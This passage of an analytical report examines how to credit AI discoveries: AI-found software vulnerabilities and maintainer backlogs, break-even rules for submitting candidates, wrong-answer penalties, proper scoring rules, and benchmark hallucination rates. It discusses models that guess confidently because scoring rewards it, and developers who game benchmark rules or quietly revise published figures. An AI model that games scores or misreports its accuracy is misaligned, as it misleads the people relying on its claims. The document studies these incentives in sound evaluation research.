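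The two percentages measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities newly known to be exploited in those six months (495, many of them published in earlier years) divided by the number published in the same six months, which must have been about 35,000. About 200 of those 35,000 were known to be exploited within a month of publication, so the comparable figure for vulnerabilities in general is between 0.6% and 1.4%.

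With only 14 cases, the 95% interval for the exploitation rate of AI-discovered bugs runs from 0.7% to 2.2%, so they could be about as likely to be exploited as other bugs or up to twice as likely. Exploitation also takes time to come to light. Vulnerabilities that joined VulnCheck's list in this period did so a median of 80 days after publication, and many of the AI finds were more recent than that.

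The other 1,047 finds may still have been valuable despite the low exploitation rate, because a patch that arrives before any attack prevents the exploitation that would have shown the bug's importance. But fixing some finds protects nobody. Stenberg describes reports in which an AI model combined curl's options in sequences that no real application would use. Announcing these as vulnerabilities makes work for everyone who has to install the update, and curl now refuses more of them.

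### Why true reports wait too

Filtering out false reports saves reading time but doesn't reduce the time needed to fix the real bugs. Suppose a project receives ten reports a week and can fix five bugs in that time. The maintainers can keep up if half the reports are true, but if a better scanner makes all ten true, the backlog grows by five bugs a week.

This has happened across the projects that Anthropic scanned. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's figures in May, which can be set beside those from November:

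| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received them | 281 | 680 |
| Findings known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers received about 150 more reports a week and patched about 23. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The situation is somewhat better than these figures suggest, because projects fix some bugs without announcing it, maintainers have had little time to address recent reports, and they will choose not to fix some minor bugs.

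Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without review by a security firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after their review. Some of the others were duplicates, and many were waiting because neither Anthropic nor the firms had the staff to report them. Other maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

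Scanning takes far less time than dealing with the findings. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that two of its teams scanned 230 of its repositories with Claude Mythos 5 in three days in August. The projects that own the code then had to deal with the findings. For each valid report, a maintainer has to confirm the bug, write and test a fix, identify the affected versions, and prepare a public notice. Anthropic found that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average.

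Waiting to report a finding makes it less valuable, because somebody else may find the same bug first. Garrity counted 18 findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those findings were still evidence that the model could find real flaws, but by then nobody needed the reports.

Companies that repair their own software move faster than open-source projects because their engineers can change the code as soon as they see the problem, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of the launch of its Claude Security product, compared with 97 known patches from all the open-source projects by the same date. Models can also help with repairs, but Stenberg found that most of the November bugs still needed a person to work out the fix, and eleven of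 the 41 were unfixed when he wrote about them.

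## Rules for giving credit

A bug bounty like curl's pays for hits and ignores false reports. Anyone who runs a leaderboard, awards a prize or trains a model also has to choose a rule for giving credit. The choice depends mostly on whether credit should go to results or to reliability.

### Results or reliability

People already credit human discoveries by their results, which is a good argument for treating AI discoveries the same way. A mathematician may spend three years on approaches that fail, but the journal prints only the proof, and nobody thinks less of the theorem because of the failures. Luck doesn't disqualify a discovery either. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 because mold happened to contaminate one of his bacterial cultures, and the drug works just as well as if he had planned it. Discounting GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture because two of the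 model's three attempts failed would apply a standard that human proofs don't have to meet.

Crediting success rates can also push developers toward easy problems. A system that proves 95 of 100 routine lemmas has a much higher success rate than one that settles two of Bloom's 68 conjectures, but most mathematicians would rather have the two settled conjectures.

The case for crediting reliability is that people usually consult a score because they are about to depend on what the system does next. A company that buys a bug scanner benefits from the bugs it will find, not the ones it found for somebody else last year. A forecaster predicting how many open problems AI will solve next year needs a success rate on problems chosen in advance.

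A safety evaluator deciding whether a model can run unattended needs to know how often it fails. An evaluator judging whether criminals could use the model to break into computers needs to know the chance of at least one success in as many attempts as the criminals could pay for, so even rare successes may matter.

The comparison with human discovery also has limits. A person can publish only so many claims in a year and loses reputation over false ones, so a published proof is rarely the one good proof among a thousand bad ones. People also look at reliability when they have to predict someone's future work, which is why a hiring committee studies an applicant's whole record, even though a prize committee can honor a single discovery.

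Both positions are right about Heelan's search of the Linux kernel, which found a bug worth fixing but was too unreliable to run unsupervised. The positions conflict when one number is used for both purposes, as when readers take a count of solved problems as a prediction. They also conflict over money. A fund that pays only for reliable systems would not have funded Heelan's search, while a bounty that pays only for hits attracts bad reports.

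### The break-even rule

Under either approach, someone has to decide whether a particular candidate is worth submitting. Let V be the value of a hit, after paying for its own check, and let C be the cost of checking and clearing a false claim. If the candidate has a probability p of being true, submitting it gains, on average,

p × V − (1 − p) × C

This is positive only if

p > C / (V + C)

If a bug is worth $5,000 to a project and a false report costs $200 of an engineer's time, a report is worth submitting when it has more than about a 4% chance of being true. For a minor bug worth $200, the break-even point is 50%.

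The same rule determines how valuable a system's hits have to be. In the example that opened this report, one system made 199 false reports for every real bug. If each false report wastes an hour, each bug would have to be worth more than 199 hours of work. The system with only 12 reports would break even if each bug were worth 12 minutes.

The rule applies to each candidate, not to the average of a list. Suppose a system has 40 candidates with a 90% chance of being true and another 60 with a 2% chance. The full list would have a precision of about 37%, well above the break-even point of 9% when V is $1,000 and C is $100. But the 60 weak candidates would lose about $4,700 on average, so the system should submit only the other 40. C is also higher when reviewers are short of time, because checking a weak report leaves them less time for better ones.

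A sender who collects the reward and bears none of C has a break-even point of zero. With curl's average reward of about $1,150, a $50 deposit that senders lost on every false report would raise the break-even point to about a 4% chance of being right. The deposit would also deter some honest researchers, so a project would have to weigh the reports it lost against the time it saved.

### Penalties for wrong answers

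If a score counts only hits, an extra candidate can raise it but never lower it, so the best strategy is to submit everything. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers only what it knows. If it also guesses the rest, it scores 64 on average, with 36 wrong answers.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that when a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, "I don't know" is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave it no credit. They argue that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training, since developers tune models to do well on such tests. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, also criticize this kind of scoring. The AI Cyber Challenge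 was an exception because its accuracy multiplier lowered scores for wrong submissions, though the penalty was lenient.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With confidence p, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. The model that guessed on 40 questions would now score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, compared with 60 if it had kept quiet.

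This is the break-even rule in another form. If t equals C/(V + C), then t/(1 − t) equals C/V, so the right penalty is the cost of a false claim divided by the value of a hit. That is 0.04 points for the $5,000 bug and 1 point for the $200 bug.

Some human exams penalize wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance tests and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues would add these penalties to mainstream AI benchmarks, such as tests of software repair, not just to special tests of hallucination. They also want the instructions to state the threshold. Evaluators can then test the same model at several thresholds and check whether it withholds more of its doubtful answers as the penalty rises.

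### Scoring stated confidence

A threshold shows only whether a system's confidence is above or below it. An evaluator can learn more by asking the system for a probability and scoring the answer with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a system its best average score when it reports its actual confidence.

Two common choices are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. If the stated probability is q, the Brier penalty is (1 − q)² when the candidate is true and q² when it is false. The logarithmic penalty is −ln q when the candidate is true and −ln(1 − q) when it is false. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of being true:

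| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Unlimited |

Stating 70% gives the lowest penalty in both columns. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more heavily, which suits a setting where one confident error could do great damage.

A system can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often candidates are true, without being competent. If 1% of candidates are true, a system that assigns a 1% probability to every candidate is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier penalty below 0.01, but its probabilities don't help anyone choose which candidates to read. Evaluators should therefore compare a system's penalty with the one it would get by always stating the base rate.

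*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea in training. The model gets one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty based on its stated confidence. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence avoids the penalty but doesn't increase the average reward. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and zero for a deliberately wrong one.

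With the logarithmic penalty, the 30% answer would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a calibration reward that is high both for right answers given with high confidence and for wrong answers given with low confidence. Such a reward can teach a model to report its uncertainty, but the model also needs a separate incentive to be right.

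### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess on its current set of 3,000 factual questions. The *hallucination rate* is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which matches the penalty of Kalai and colleagues at t = 0.5. Because the questions test recall, the results show a model's readiness to guess and not its ability to discover anything.

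Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Subtracting points for wrong answers can erase a large lead. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on an older set of questions, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and Argon 50%, but their net scores were 43 and 42. The penalty can also reverse a ranking. On the newer questions, Carbon answered 58% correctly and had a net score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower net score, 48, but that score implies that it answered more questions correctly, about 65%.

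The next table adds Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the benchmark, and shows what the same answers would score under heavier penalties. The wrong-answer figures and the last two columns are approximate because they come from rounded numbers.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Score at penalty 1 | At penalty 3 | At penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
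| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.5 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable 5.2 comes first with no penalty for wrong answers and with a penalty of 1, although it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. It can answer so many more questions than the other models that it has fewer left to guess on. At a penalty of 3 it is roughly level with Carbon, and at 9 Argon is clearly ahead. The models had no chance to adapt to the heavier penalties, and a model told that a wrong answer loses nine points might refuse far more questions. Kalai and colleagues make the general point that when the instructions don't state a threshold, no model is best for every purpose unless it is always right.

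A model can easily have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. The rate also depends on the questions. When Artificial Analysis introduced a new set with faulty questions removed or revised, Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed.

### Objections and replies

**Penalties for wrong answers may suppress rare, valuable finds.** Suppose a proposed proof has a 2% chance of being right, would be worth $1 million if it is right, and would take $2,000 of an expert's time to reject. Submitting it gains about $18,000 on average, but a system that loses one point per wrong answer would score better by withholding it.

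This is a good reason not to use the same penalty everywhere. By the break-even rule, the penalty here should be 0.002 points, and the system should submit anything with more than about a 0.2% chance of being right. A system can also list long shots separately with honest probabilities, so that only people who want to take the gamble spend time on them. The penalty should apply to false claims that somebody else has to check, not to attempts that the system discards itself. If Lean rejects 99 proofs before accepting one, the failures use computing time but no mathematician's time.

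**The weights are subjective.** Nobody can say exactly what a theorem about Sidon sets is worth, or how many minor bugs equal a serious one. Kalai and colleagues concede that penalties would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but that this is impractical because the harm varies too much between users. They also concede that their thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary. Their scheme treats all errors alike, so a wrong severity rating could lose as many points as an invented bug.

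Counting only hits is itself a value judgment, because it sets the penalty for a false claim at zero. Evaluators can instead publish the numbers of right and wrong answers and let readers choose their own penalty. They can also check how much the ranking depends on that penalty. In the table, Fable 5.2 leads at any penalty below about 3 and Argon at any penalty above about 4, so a reader who sets it at 0.5 and one who sets it at 2 would both rank Fable 5.2 first.

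**Developers can game some published rules.** Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on its factual questions a weight of 10% in its overall index, and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. A model that refused every question would score zero on accuracy and perfectly on hallucination, so it would get a third of the credit available for the two without showing any knowledge. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because refusing every question earns zero.

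A proper scoring rule works better when it is public, since a system can't respond sensibly to a penalty it doesn't know about. But it relies on developers wanting the highest average score, and some only want to come first. Suppose two systems are tied with one question left, and a right answer adds a point while a wrong one subtracts a point. A system with a 40% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average by answering, but answering is its only chance of pulling ahead.

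Keeping test questions private makes it harder to train a model on them. Artificial Analysis bases 60% of its index on evaluations with private questions or answers. On its factual benchmark, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so there was no sign that developers had trained their models on the public questions.

No scoring formula can stop a developer from choosing easy problems, splitting one bug into five reports or leaving out failed runs, so someone other than the developer has to choose the problems, merge the duplicates and log the runs. Published results can also change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of Astra's figures and continued to change others after launch. Such changes may be legitimate corrections, but readers can judge them only if the developer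 keeps the old figures and explains the new ones.

### Two systems on one score sheet

Suppose two systems, Prolific and Selective, work on the same 200 open problems. Each makes 20 attempts per problem at $5 per attempt and submits at most one proof per problem. Experts then spend five hours on each proof, at $100 an hour. A system's repeat rate is the share of its solved problems that it solves again in a second run.

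| | Prolific | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Candidates | 160 | 15 |
| Hits | 24 | 12 |
| Precision | 15% | 80% |
| Repeat rate | 25% (6 of 24) | 92% (11 of 12) |
| Checking hours | 800 | 75 |
| Computing and checking cost | $100,000 | $27,500 |
| Cost per verified finding | $4,167 | $2,292 |

A score that counts only hits puts Prolific ahead by 24 to 12. With a penalty of one point per false proof, Selective wins by 9 to −112. People with different purposes would also choose differently:

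| Purpose | What to compare | Prolific | Selective | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve as many problems as possible in one run | Hits | 24 | 12 | Prolific |
| Decide whether to read an unchecked proof | Precision | 15% | 80% | Selective |
| Get proofs cheaply with expert checking | Cost per hit | $4,167 | $2,292 | Selective |
| Get proofs cheaply when Lean checks them for free | Cost per hit | $833 | $1,667 | Prolific |
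| Depend on solving the same problems again | Repeat rate | 25% | 92% | Selective |
| Solve more problems with a second run | New hits | 18 | 1 | Prolific |

In the last row, each system is assumed to get as many hits in the second run as in the first. Prolific's low repeat rate then helps it, because most of its second-run hits are new. After two runs, Prolific has solved 42 different problems and Selective has solved 13.

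A buyer who pays for expert checking also has to consider what a proof is worth. Prolific costs $72,500 more than Selective and yields 12 more proofs, so it is the better purchase only if each proof is worth more than about $6,000. At $3,000 per proof, Selective nets $8,500 and Prolific loses $28,000. At $20,000 per proof, Prolific nets $380,000 and Selective $212,500.

If the 200 problems were computer networks and the hits were successful break-ins, a safety evaluator would worry more about Prolific. An attacker can usually tell right away whether a break-in worked, so the 136 false claims would hardly matter, and running Prolific again would open up many new targets. But this doesn't show that Prolific is the better choice to defend a network without supervision, because there every false alarm could shut down something people need.
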